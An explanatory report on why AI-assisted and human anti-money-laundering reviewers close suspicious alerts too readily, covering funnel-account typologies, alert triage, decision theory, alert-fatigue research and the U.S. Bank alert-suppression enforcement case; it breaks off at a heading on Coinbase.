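# Alert fatigue and pressure to close cases in AI-assisted anti-money-laundering review

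## What happens to an alert between being raised and being closed?

Money laundering is making criminal proceeds look like lawful income. A drug trafficker with a million dollars in cash cannot buy a house with it without raising questions. The cash has to enter a bank, move through accounts and companies until its origin is hard to trace, and come back as something ordinary, such as payment for goods. Because much of this happens through banks and payment firms, governments require these firms to monitor their customers' transactions and to send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect laundering or another crime. US firms filed 4.7 million SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed staff at six federal agencies and estimated that 72 per cent of those who ran investigations between 2015 and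 2018 used SARs or the other reports that banks must file.

Firms handle too many payments for staff to read them all, so they use transaction monitoring software to check customers' transactions against rules or models and raise alerts. An alert is a flag on a customer or transaction that a person or software must either close or pass on. Most alerts concern lawful activity, and firms use statistical models, and lately AI agents, to rank alerts, close them or recommend closing them. But people and software also close some alerts that fit a laundering pattern the authorities have already described, and that a competent investigator would have reported. How that can happen depends on the route an alert takes, which US regulators have set out in some detail.

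### Typologies and the funnel account

A "typology" is a documented pattern of laundering. Authorities publish typologies so that firms can look for them. For example, FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects SARs, urged banks to watch for Chinese laundering networks that serve Mexican drug cartels.

The funnel account is an older and simpler typology. FinCEN's *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (2014) defines it as an account that receives multiple cash deposits in one area, often below the cash reporting threshold, with the money withdrawn in a different area soon afterwards. After Mexico restricted deposits of US cash in 2010, traffickers needed another way to bring their dollars home. A business owner who colludes with them opens an account at a bank with branches in many states. Several people then deposit drug cash at branches far from where the account was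 opened, keeping each deposit under $10,000 to avoid the identification and record-keeping requirements for larger sums. Some of these depositors are students or unemployed people whom the traffickers pay, and they may know nothing about the business. An intermediary wires the money to a company that sells goods, which are shipped abroad and sold for local currency. The traffickers end up with pesos that appear to come from legitimate trade.

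FinCEN gives the example of a produce company in Southern California whose account receives small cash deposits in Chicago, Indianapolis and Minneapolis. Its outgoing payments also look odd for a produce company, such as cheques to a leather-goods business or a wire to a textile manufacturer in China. Neither feature proves laundering. FinCEN warned that some of these red flags can be legitimate in the right circumstances, and told banks to weigh them together and against what they expect of the customer. An alert is a typology match if its facts fit a known typology, whether or not anyone later proves laundering.

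Publishing a typology changes what banks report. Banking Exchange, a trade magazine, reported that 123 SARs mentioned funnel accounts in the year before the May 2014 advisory, and nearly 10,000 did in the rest of 2014. Part of that increase is probably labelling, since FinCEN had asked banks to include the words "funnel account" in their reports. The counts alone don't show how much of the rest was activity that banks had previously closed or never flagged.

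### One alert, from the rule to the report

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice on the paperwork burden of SARs, splits the work into six stages: running a monitoring system, reviewing its alerts, building some alerts into cases, reviewing the cases, documenting decisions not to file, and filing. The order is a fair guide, though FinCEN acknowledged that cases sometimes return to an earlier stage.

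Suppose a customer of a hypothetical bank behaves like the produce company FinCEN describes. Over ten days, its account receives nine cash deposits totaling about $76,000 at branches in three Midwestern cities. Each deposit is made on a different day, and none exceeds $9,600. Two days later, the customer wires most of the money to a textile manufacturer in China.

The bank's funnel-account rule flags repeated cash deposits under $10,000, made outside the account's home region, that pass a set total within a set number of days. The manual for US bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, contains a comparable filter for cash transactions of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. (FFIEC is the council through which the federal bank regulators set common examination standards.) A filter that fired only on more than $10,000 of cash in a day would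 miss all nine deposits. More adaptive systems compare an account with its own past or with similar customers. FFIEC cautions against relying on the past alone, because an account may never have behaved like others of its type. For example, an account used as a funnel since it opened would show no change from its own past.

The alert goes to first-level review. The reviewer at the invented bank sees the name of the rule, the nine deposits that triggered it, earlier alerts on the account, and the customer's profile, which describes a produce wholesaler and gives its expected turnover and risk rating. The reviewer must decide whether the alert points to a real potential risk or is a false positive, the trade's term for an alert on legitimate activity. The deposits could have an innocent explanation, since produce wholesalers handle cash and this one may have customers in the Midwest.

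If the reviewer accepts that explanation, they close the alert, leaving a short record with the alert number, the rule, the reviewer's name, the time, a reason code, and perhaps a sentence such as "cash-intensive business, out-of-state sales consistent with profile". The record includes the reason for closing but not what the reviewer never opened. In this example, it does not mention the wire to the textile manufacturer, which fits the produce business badly.

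Escalation means passing the alert on for a fuller investigation. An investigator gathers the account history, the account-opening documents and information on any related accounts, and searches news and subscription databases. FFIEC also expects a bank's fraud and anti-money-laundering departments to share what they know. The investigator now has the wire, the unidentified depositors and the distance between the branches in one file, and writes up conclusions and recommends whether to submit a suspicious activity report.

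A designated person or a committee then decides whether to file a SAR. The bank does not have to prove or even identify a crime, because investigating crime is law enforcement's job. For transactions of $5,000 or more, the bank only needs reason to suspect laundering, or activity that has no apparent lawful purpose and for which it knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. FFIEC calls the decision "inherently subjective" and directs examiners to judge a bank's process more than its individual decisions. If the decision is to file, staff write a narrative of the activity and submit the SAR by a deadline that runs from the finding of suspicion, not the alert.

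If the firm decides not to file a suspicious activity report, the case closes, and the record should be fuller than the first reviewer's sentence. In its manual, FFIEC asks banks to document the specific reason for filing or not filing, but does not prescribe a format. But in October 2025, US regulators, including the credit-union supervisor NCUA (2025), stated that the law does not require a firm to document a decision not to file. FFIEC now refers its examiners to that guidance, which leaves the content of a closure record largely to the firm.

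FinCEN's notice estimated that the average review of a new case takes 20 minutes and that writing up a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes 25. It did not estimate the time for first-level review because FinCEN lacked the data. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, industry groups disputed FinCEN's calculations, citing a bank survey that found 21.41 hours of work for every SAR filed, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours.

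### Five places where software can act

The earliest is suppression, a setting that stops an alert from being raised or from reaching a reviewer. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), an enforcement document against U.S. Bank, describes two forms. The bank ran 22 detection queries and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. It also had a 90-day rule that prevented an account that had recently set off an alert from setting off another from those queries, regardless of how suspicious its activity was or how the first alert was resolved. Under such a rule, a reviewer who wrongly closed the produce company's alert in March would get no alert about its deposits in April and May. Suppression leaves no closure record, because there is no alert to close. FFIEC instructs examiners to check that a bank does not set its alert volume solely to match its staffing.

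The next step is triage, which means scoring and ranking alerts by expected risk to decide which ones to close, queue or escalate. A typical model uses past alerts and reviewers' decisions on them to estimate how likely each new alert is to end in a report. High-scoring alerts go to the front of the queue or to experienced staff, and low-scoring ones wait. Regulators have encouraged this approach. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, named machine learning as a possible remedy for "excessive false positive alerts" in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). Its *AML/CFT Regtech* (2023) had already included a case study of machine learning in alert handling. If the system only ranks alerts, a person still decides every one, though the produce company's alert may reach that person late and with a low score.

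The account of the remaining three places is inferred from the alert's route, not drawn from a documented case. In automatic closure, software closes an alert without a person's decision, most simply when the score falls below a cut-off. The closure record then holds a score, a model version and perhaps a standard sentence. Nobody has looked at the deposits, but the alert exists, so an auditor can include it in a later sample. Suppressed activity can be reviewed later only if the firm looks for activity it never flagged.

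A language model can also read the alert and the customer's profile, recommend closure, and draft the rationale, for example that the customer is a cash-intensive business with out-of-state sales. The reviewer accepts the draft, edits it, or overrides the recommendation, either by keeping open an alert the system recommended closing or by closing one it recommended keeping open. The note is filed under the reviewer's name. Unless the system logs the draft and the time the reviewer spent on it, someone reading the note a year later may be unable to tell whether the reviewer considered the deposits or just accepted the draft.

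An AI agent automates the most, taking over the first reviewer's work and some or all of the investigator's. It is a language model with access to the bank's records and search tools, and it gathers the evidence and closes or escalates the alert itself. Its record can be much richer than a human's because it can log every search, but even with a complete log, the agent may have missed the step that mattered.

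Firms can apply suppression, scoring and drafting in sequence, with each layer working only on the alerts the previous one let through. An alert that isn't suppressed may still get a low score and then a draft recommending closure.

### How many alerts prove innocent

Bankers and vendors often repeat that more than 90 per cent of alerts are false positives. The figure tends to travel without its origin: PCBB (2018), in a newsletter for community bankers, passed it on as something that "research finds". A better basis exists. For the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by a lobby group for large US banks, 19 member banks reported that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs in 2017. That is 4 SARs for every 100 alerts. (The same survey contains another 4 per cent, the median share of SARs that drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement,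 and the two are easy to mix up.)

Other figures vary widely. A paper on the website of Swift, the bank-messaging network, put false positives at roughly 70 to 95 per cent and warned that such data are hard to collect. GAO described a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs, equal to about 0.1 per cent of alerts. The 11 banks in that study are not representative of the industry.

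Dividing SARs by alerts is also a crude measure. One SAR can cover several alerts, which makes the alerts look worse than they were, but the banks' SAR totals included fraud reports while their alert totals did not, which makes the alerts look better. "Over 90 per cent" reasonably describes large US banks in 2017 but is not a reliable figure for any particular firm.

In the same survey, thirteen banks told the Bank Policy Institute that, on average, 42 per cent of their cases became SARs. If 4 per cent of alerts end in a SAR, we can roughly estimate that only about one alert in ten becomes a case. The other nine close at first-level review, which is the shortest and least documented stage.

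*Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (Court, 2026), testimony to Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute, defined false positives as "the misidentification of legitimate activity as suspicious". Banks cannot count these directly, because nobody establishes whether the activity behind most closed alerts was legitimate. Instead, they count the alerts that their own reviewers closed or did not report. A team that closes alerts too readily therefore has a higher "false-positive rate", which then seems to justify closing them readily. A filed SAR does not prove guilt either, and Court complained that penalties for omissions push banks into low-value filings.

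An invented bank avoids the problem because we can choose its true figures. The produce company's bank has 10,000 alerts a month, and 500 of them are reportable, meaning that a full and competent investigation of each would lead to a SAR.

| | Alerts a month | Reportable | Not reportable | Share not reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Funnel-account rule | 150 | 20 | 130 | 87% |

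The 95 per cent is a share of alerts, not of innocent customers, though a statistician might read "false-positive rate" as the latter. If the bank had a million customers, nearly all of them innocent, and each of the 9,500 false alerts fell on a different innocent customer, the software would flag just under 1 per cent of innocent customers in a month. The reviewer sees only the alerts. A reviewer who closed all 10,000 unread would be right 95 per cent of the time but would miss every reportable alert, including the 20 funnel accounts.

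## Why do overloaded reviewers lean towards closing?

At the produce company's bank, 95 per cent of alerts don't merit a report, so a reviewer who closes 95 per cent of them may be doing the job well. Closure bias is the fault of closing more alerts than the evidence and the actual harm of a missed case justify. People in the industry usually blame this on alert fatigue. Osterrieder (2025), in teaching slides on money-laundering controls, gives the familiar account, in which rules raise thousands of alerts a day, reviewers have 30 to 60 minutes for each and hundreds waiting, and the pressure to clear the backlog encourages rubber-stamping.

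That explanation is plausible, but it combines three separate causes. Fatigue is a loss of attention after many alerts that turn out to be innocent. The rarity of true cases can make even a fresh, careful reviewer miss them. Incentives matter because closing is usually quicker and safer for the reviewer than escalating. The distinction matters because rest doesn't remove a quota, and removing a quota doesn't make true cases more common. Most of the experiments below come from radiology, baggage screening and primary care, so we can only infer how they apply to banks.

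### When closing is the right decision

Signal detection theory, which studies how people decide on uncertain evidence, gives a rule for when to escalate. Let p be the share of alerts that are reportable. The evidence ratio is how many times more often the facts in front of the reviewer turn up in reportable alerts than in the rest. The expected cost of closing is the chance that the alert is reportable multiplied by the cost of a miss. The expected cost of escalating is the chance that it isn't reportable multiplied by the cost of a needless escalation. Escalating is better when closing has the higher expected cost, which works out as:

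evidence ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless escalation / cost of a miss)

When p is 5 per cent, the first term is 95/5, or 19. If both errors are equally harmful, the reviewer should escalate only when the facts are more than 19 times as common among reportable alerts as among other alerts. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a needless escalation, the threshold falls to 1.9.

Suppose that small cash deposits in three distant cities are eight times as common among the bank's reportable alerts as among the others. The produce company's alert then has about a 30 per cent chance of being reportable. A reviewer who closes it will be right seven times in ten, so closing is correct if a missed report and a needless escalation are equally bad. If a missed report is ten times as bad, closing is a mistake, even though it will usually turn out fine. If the reviewer also opens the wire to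 the textile manufacturer and the combined evidence is 40 times as common among reportable alerts, escalating is correct under either weighting of the errors.

The value of p also depends on which alerts the reviewer has in mind. Of the 150 alerts that the funnel-account rule raises each month, 20 are reportable, so the first term for that rule is 130/20, or 6.5. A reviewer who brings the bank-wide expectation to a funnel-account alert sets the bar almost three times too high. (The evidence should then be whatever distinguishes this alert from others under the same rule, since the 20 in 150 already takes account of the deposits that set it off.)

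The least certain input is how bad it is to miss a real case. A miss can lead to a fine, and it includes the harm from whatever crime the money came from. One sensible person could judge it five times as bad as a needless escalation, and another fifty times. Some disputes about whether a bank closes too many alerts are disagreements about this ratio.

The rule also helps separate the causes. A tired reviewer gathers less evidence, so the ratio never reaches 40. A reviewer under a quota weighs the consequences for themselves instead of the true consequences of a mistake. The rarity of real cases justifies requiring stronger evidence, but experiments suggest that it also makes people search less.

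### What rarity does to a search

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports higher miss rates in other laboratory studies, with untrained people missing 40 per cent or more of targets in some experiments where a tenth or fewer of the images contained one.

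Even a reviewer with sound judgement will miss a larger share of true cases when they are rarer, because the bar for flagging one is higher. If the two errors are equally bad, the decision rule raises that bar from 1 to 99 as prevalence falls from 50 to 1 per cent. But people also seem to stop looking sooner, which researchers call a lower quitting threshold. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* provides some of the evidence. Searches for rare targets are faster, and in many of the misses the person never looked at the target. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists attribute more than a third of their missed cancers to an incomplete search of this kind. A bank reviewer would do the same by reading the nine deposits, finding a plausible explanation for them, and closing the alert without opening the outgoing payments.

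Simple habit may explain some of the misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that after hundreds of empty images, people get used to pressing the key for "absent" and press it before they have finished looking. If this habit accounts for much of the effect, the effect may carry over poorly to work in which closing a case takes several steps and a written reason, but it would carry over better to a screen where one click accepts a ready-made closure note.

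The effect holds for experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. The service had missed a much higher share of the cancers than these six did, up to 30 per cent according to the later summary in *Individual differences*. This is stronger evidence than the laboratory work because trained people were doing their real job and the cases were identical. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport security officers also show the effect, and that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare.

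Fatigue may not be the reason people miss rare cases. Older research on vigilance did find that people miss rare signals, but those signals were fleeting, so a moment's inattention was enough to lose one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist chooses to move on. An alert does too, so the screening studies are the better comparison, though the tasks still differ. A radiologist looks for a shape in an image, while an alert reviewer reads records across several systems and judges whether a story makes sense. Reportable cases are also far more common among alerts, at 5 per cent in the invented bank, than cancers are in screening, at three or four per thousand women. It is not yet clear whether rarity has the same effect on people who review alerts.

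If it does, extra time alone may not help much. *Individual differences* lists seven ways Wolfe and colleagues later tried to reduce the effect. Neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having two people search together raised detection. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, but these also raised false alarms, as one would expect if people had become more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing one. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did, but prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

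### Fatigue, and how little anyone has measured it

Most research on alert fatigue comes from medicine, where software interrupts doctors with drug warnings and care reminders. In that research, to "override" an alert means to dismiss it, which is equivalent to closing an alert at a bank.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of clinics in and around New York. The records covered three and a half years and included almost 1.3 million reminders and about 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers tested two explanations for alert fatigue. The first was cognitive overload, in which clinicians face too much information to pick out what matters. The second was desensitisation, in which they grow used to an alert and respond to it less over time.

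The results for reminders favoured a specific kind of overload. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. This is a relative fall, so an acceptance rate of 20 per cent would become 14. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. But clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits did not accept fewer reminders, so total workload, which is what people usually mean by overload, made no detectable difference.

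Ancker and colleagues found little evidence that clinicians become desensitised to repeated reminders. Of the six new reminders that ran long enough to test this, only one showed acceptance peaking early and then falling. It recommended flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and the paper cites an earlier trial in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

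Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the drug alerts, so the rate had little room to fall and the alerts were almost useless for testing either idea. Clinicians who dismissed a drug alert once dismissed 99.9 per cent of its repeats for the same patient. With reminders, they dismissed 88 per cent of repeats if they had dismissed the first one and 52 per cent if they had accepted it.

Bank alerts also repeat. If a reviewer closes the produce company's alert in March and the rule flags the account again in April, the April reviewer sees the March closure on the screen. As in the clinics, the second alert may get less thought than the first, even though a second month of deposits in distant cities should count as further evidence. This is an inference from a different job, where repeat alerts often contained nothing new.

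Ancker and colleagues did not establish whether the dismissals were wrong. Many medical alerts deserve dismissal, just as most bank alerts deserve closing. Clinicians may also have learned how often each kind of alert is useful and responded in proportion, which is known as probability matching. If so, lower acceptance reflects experience more than exhaustion. An earlier, smaller study that they cite is more relevant to wrongful closure because expert reviewers judged which dismissals of drug-interaction alerts were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate dismissals was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time.

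Such judgements of appropriateness are uncommon. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported how often clinicians dismissed alerts, but only three reported whether the dismissals were appropriate. Only one review gave a criterion for deciding whether alert fatigue was present. It used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes the link between the two that a researcher would want to test.

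Ray and colleagues propose a better measure: a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it. They also suggest comparing dismissal rates across types of alert. Fatigue is a plausible cause if people dismiss every type at a similarly high rate, but if they dismiss one type far more than others, they may have misjudged it or it may be poorly designed.

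A rising closure rate is weak evidence that a bank's reviewers are fatigued. A new rule that raises thousands of poor alerts will push the rate up even if no reviewer is tired. To tell whether fatigue or a bad rule caused the rise, the bank needs to track recall, the share of reportable alerts that its reviewers keep open, from a period before the load increased.

Interviews can suggest how people come to dismiss alerts. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described time pressure, too much information, and alerts that appeared when they had opened a record for another purpose. One participant reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because they were too poor for anyone to rely on. A bank reviewer can't ignore the system, because every alert needs a recorded decision. A reviewer who has given up on the alerts will close them quickly,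 and those closures will look like any others in the file.

### What an escalation costs the reviewer

Incentives can push reviewers towards closing alerts even when they are paying full attention. If 25 reviewers share the bank's 10,000 alerts a month and each works 20 days, each must clear 20 alerts in an eight-hour day. If a closure takes 20 minutes and an escalation, with its longer write-up, takes an hour, a reviewer can escalate two alerts and close 18 in exactly eight hours. On a day when five alerts deserve escalation, the same work takes ten hours. The reviewer can stay late, miss the quota, skim the other alerts, or find an innocent explanation for three of the five.

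Two escalations in 20 is one in ten, roughly the share of alerts that became cases at the large US banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey. The match is partly due to the times chosen here, but it illustrates how a quota based on last year's escalation rate tends to reproduce that rate, whatever this year's alerts contain.

The reviewer's own decision rule also favours closing more than the bank's does. The bank benefits from a justified escalation, but the reviewer spends an extra 40 minutes on any escalation, justified or not. A miss harms the reviewer only if someone discovers it. Suppose the reviewer would give up 20 hours of free time to avoid a reprimand for a miss, and one miss in 50 is discovered. A miss is then equivalent to an expected loss of 24 minutes, which is less than the time an escalation takes. On these numbers, a purely self-interested reviewer would close an alert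 even when certain that it was reportable. Many real reviewers escalate anyway out of conscience and professional pride, but the bank would be relying on those qualities to offset its own quota.

Staff recollections describe pressure of this general kind but give little evidence of its size. In Financial Advisor's *Deutsche Bank's U.S. Unit Kept Billions In Dirty Money Flowing*, a former compliance officer recalled that when colleagues in Florida asked for broader scrutiny of certain clients, some superiors told them to concentrate on the transaction in front of them, file the paperwork and move on. That instruction is especially harmful with funnel accounts, which nobody can recognise from a single deposit. In an uncorroborated account in Bublish's *Dark Money Private Spies*, Everett Stern, who worked on international wires for HSBC in Delaware, writes that "My job at HSBC was to close alerts"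 and that he and his colleagues were unqualified for it.

Discouragement, as well as lack of time, may lead reviewers to close cases. ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine* draws on interviews with more than a dozen former HSBC compliance officers who had deep concerns about the bank's programme. It quotes Alexis Grullon asking why they were filing SARs when "Nothing is actually being done." If escalating seems to achieve nothing, even a conscientious reviewer has less reason to spend the extra 40 minutes.

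Banks usually set quotas to fit a budget. The OCC (2024), which supervises US national banks, faulted Bank of America for not devoting enough resources to case investigations. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that the bank framed a 2021 change to its monitoring around "case load reduction". In Sweden, Camilla Linder, who chairs the finance workers' union, told Realtid's *Otydliga regler bakom stängda konton* that banks cut staff as soon as they introduce digital systems, before seeing whether the systems reduce the workload. She also described "hidden overtime", which staff work without telling colleagues or managers. A bank that bases its quotas on recorded hours will therefore underestimate how long careful work takes.

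Under the US federal whistleblower programme, someone who reports serious violations may receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, according to Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026). That reward could outweigh any quota for a reviewer whose manager orders alerts closed unread. It does not help in the ordinary case, where the reviewer is behind and nobody has given such an order.

### The pressure to report too much

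The best-known economic theory of the subject predicts the opposite error, reporting too much. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models a bank that sees an imperfect signal about a transaction and decides whether to report it. The government fines the bank if investigators prove laundering that it did not report, but never for reporting an innocent transaction. The bank can't convey in a short report how suspicious it was, so investigators see only whether a report exists.

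Suppose 5 per cent of transactions involve laundering, and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time for both laundering and legitimate transactions. By the model's formulas, the chance of laundering is about 32 per cent after a high signal and 0.6 per cent after a low one. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a report costs the bank $500 and investigators discover 1 per cent of unreported laundering. With a fine of $5 million, the expected penalty for not reporting is about $16,000 after a high signal and $290 after a low one, so the bank reports only the transactions with a high signal. With a fine of $25 million, the expected penalty after a low signal rises to about $1,450, which is more than the cost of a report. The bank then reports every transaction, and investigators can't use its reports to tell which ones are suspicious.

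Takáts therefore recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that a bank bears some of the cost of a needless one. He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because a government that cares more about it will investigate more, which raises the chance of discovery and so the expected penalty from the same fine. In support, he points out that US fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions for money laundering fell. That fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for many other reasons. Even so, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues call excessive reporting a crucial shortcoming that any anti-money-laundering system has to address.

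Italian data complicate the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed them with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. If the banks had already been reporting everything worth reporting, the extra pressure should have produced mostly low-quality reports. Some banks had evidently been leaving out useful reports, though the result doesn't show whether their software never flagged the activity or their reviewers closed the alerts.

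Over-reporting and closure bias can exist in the same bank because the consequences fall on different people. The fines in Takáts's model fall on the firm, and they weigh most on whoever signs the decision not to file, who has the full case to read. The first-level reviewer has a queue to clear, a few minutes for each alert and a reason code to enter. Personal liability could make these reviewers more cautious. Linder said that Swedish bank advisers answer personally for their cases and can lose their licences over serious mistakes, and that unclear rules sometimes lead them to a more cautious decision than the case requires. These advisers deal with customers rather than review alerts, but the contrast fits the decision rule, because employees err towards caution when a miss threatens their own jobs, even though this keeps customers waiting.

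## What happened at firms that suppressed alerts or closed them carelessly?

In banking, the best evidence of closure pressure comes from enforcement cases, because regulators and prosecutors can read a firm's internal memos and make it investigate the alerts it skipped. In the cases below, U.S. Bank stopped many alerts from being raised, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase hired contractors who cleared a backlog badly, and a Californian subsidiary of the Dutch bank Rabobank exempted customers from review.

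### U.S. Bank: alert numbers set by headcount

From 2004 to 2014, U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a commercial program called SearchSpace. The *Complaint* (2018) from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes two ways the program raised alerts. One was the set of 22 queries, or rules, mentioned earlier. The other was a tool called Security Blanket, which scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account or customer, and raised alerts on the highest totals.

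The vendor recommended a fixed number of Security Blanket alerts a month, and the bank followed that advice instead of investigating everything above a chosen score. Under a fixed number, whether an account sets off an alert depends on other customers' activity as well as its own. Suppose the produce company has the 400th-highest score in a month when the cap is 500, so an investigator sees it. If the bank then doubles in size with the same mix of customers, about 800 accounts will score at least as high, and the produce company will no longer set off an alert, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. U.S. Bank did grow while it cut the monthly number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009.

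The bank kept its caps low because it had few people to review alerts. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators, and it still had only about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. FinCEN quotes an employee's note that the number of alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In December 2009, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and forecast a 47 per cent rise in alerts. The officer brought up the staffing problem again the following April. The chief compliance officer instead fitted the monitoring to the existing staff. Even a conscientious reviewer could not correct this, because the missing alerts never reached the queue.

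U.S. Bank had good evidence of what it was missing. From 2007 it ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators examined a sample of activity just under the alert limits. In November 2011, staff concluded that, on average, 50 per cent of the transactions reviewed in the past year's tests had led to a SAR. (The U.S. Attorney's Office gives the averages as between 30 and 80 per cent.) As a rough comparison, large US banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed about 4 SARs for every 100 alerts in 2017. The activity U.S. Bank was ignoring therefore appeared far more likely to merit a report than an ordinary alert.

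The tests sampled the suppressed activity closest to the limits. Activity further below them would probably have yielded less, so the 50 per cent figure can't be applied to everything the bank suppressed. But it is strong evidence that the limits were badly set. At a 50 per cent yield, someone who thought a miss was exactly as bad as a wasted investigation would have no reason to prefer suppressing an alert to investigating it, and most people would think a miss was worse.

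Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that the bank would review more alerts. Instead, the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they kept revealing a problem it was not fixing. The 2009 memo had already noted that a regulator could cite the tests as a reason to review more alerts. Managers have a reason not to measure how much suspicious activity their bank misses, because the results can be used as evidence against it.

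Other checks at the bank failed too. The employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the documents that were supposed to validate it, and a colleague signed them after checking only that they made sense. In 2013, the compliance chief removed references to the caps from a draft presentation for the chief executive. An employee left resource limits out of meeting minutes for fear of the OCC's reaction, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. The bank began to fix the problem only in June 2014, after questions from the OCC led the bank's chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers.

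### How much U.S. Bank missed

Several reviews produced figures, and they measure different things.

| What the review covered | Sample or period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts below the query limits | 68 accounts flagged in 2013 | 26 (38%) "productive or potentially productive" |
| Accounts below the Security Blanket limit | 97 accounts | 21 (22%) "productive or potentially productive" |
| Repeat alerts blocked by the 90-day rule | Three queries, 2013 | About 6,888 "productive" alerts |
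| Look-back on the alert limits | Six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014 | 987 late SARs on over $220 million |
| Separate look-back on queries | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 late SARs on over $90 million |

A consultant the bank hired in 2014 sampled the 68 and 97 accounts and classed activity as "productive or potentially productive" if the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for it. That standard is close to the legal test for a SAR, but the result is not a count of missed reports, since the bank might have found an explanation with more work. The 6,888 alerts, which the U.S. Attorney's Office rounds down to "as many as 6,000", are not a count of missed reports either. Several alerts could concern one customer and end in a single report, although the estimate covers only three queries.

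The late SARs are firmer evidence because the bank investigated the activity and decided to report it. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of them, covering more than $318 million, to alert suppression. That total combines the last two rows of the table, and some of the reports may have been late for other reasons. The bank had widened some queries and lifted their caps, so the 987 reports include activity that the old rules might not have flagged even without a cap. The 541 come from a period after the bank had begun removing its limits. However, each look-back covered only about six months of practices that had lasted for years, and FinCEN expected a longer one would have found many more.

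The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of cutting it to 500. The higher limit would have added at most 16,500 alerts over those 33 months, so the extra alerts would have produced at least 3.4 SARs per 100, close to the 4 per 100 at large banks in 2017. By this estimate, the alerts the bank cut were of about ordinary quality, so the cap is hard to defend as a way of removing noise.

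The bank also left alerts from its systems unread. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that the bank had checked fewer than 100 of more than 57,000 flagged customers, though that total may include some duplicates. Branch staff had filled in forms about suspicious Western Union transfers by non-customers, but the anti-money-laundering department didn't investigate the forms until June 2013. The consultant thought the bank had failed to file about 77 SARs as a result. Adding the late reports on those transfers and on high-risk customers to the 1,528 brings the total to 2,121 SARs from 24,179 new alerts, or about 9 per 100 alerts.

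In one prominent case, U.S. Bank did not promptly report a problem its own investigator had found, so more alerts would not have helped. Scott Tucker ran an illegal payday-lending business and moved most of its revenue through the bank, using accounts in the names of companies nominally owned by Native American tribes. After press reports about him in September 2011, the bank reviewed his accounts, and the investigator told supervisors that he "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed the tribal companies' accounts but filed no SAR. It kept Tucker's other accounts and opened new ones, which together took in over $176 million more from the business. It reported him only after prosecutors served a subpoena in November 2013.

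In February 2018, the bank's parent company agreed to pay a $528 million penalty in return for deferral of the criminal charges. That sum included a $75 million penalty from the OCC. The bank agreed to pay another $70 million to settle FinCEN's case.

### Coinbase: a backlog cleared on paper

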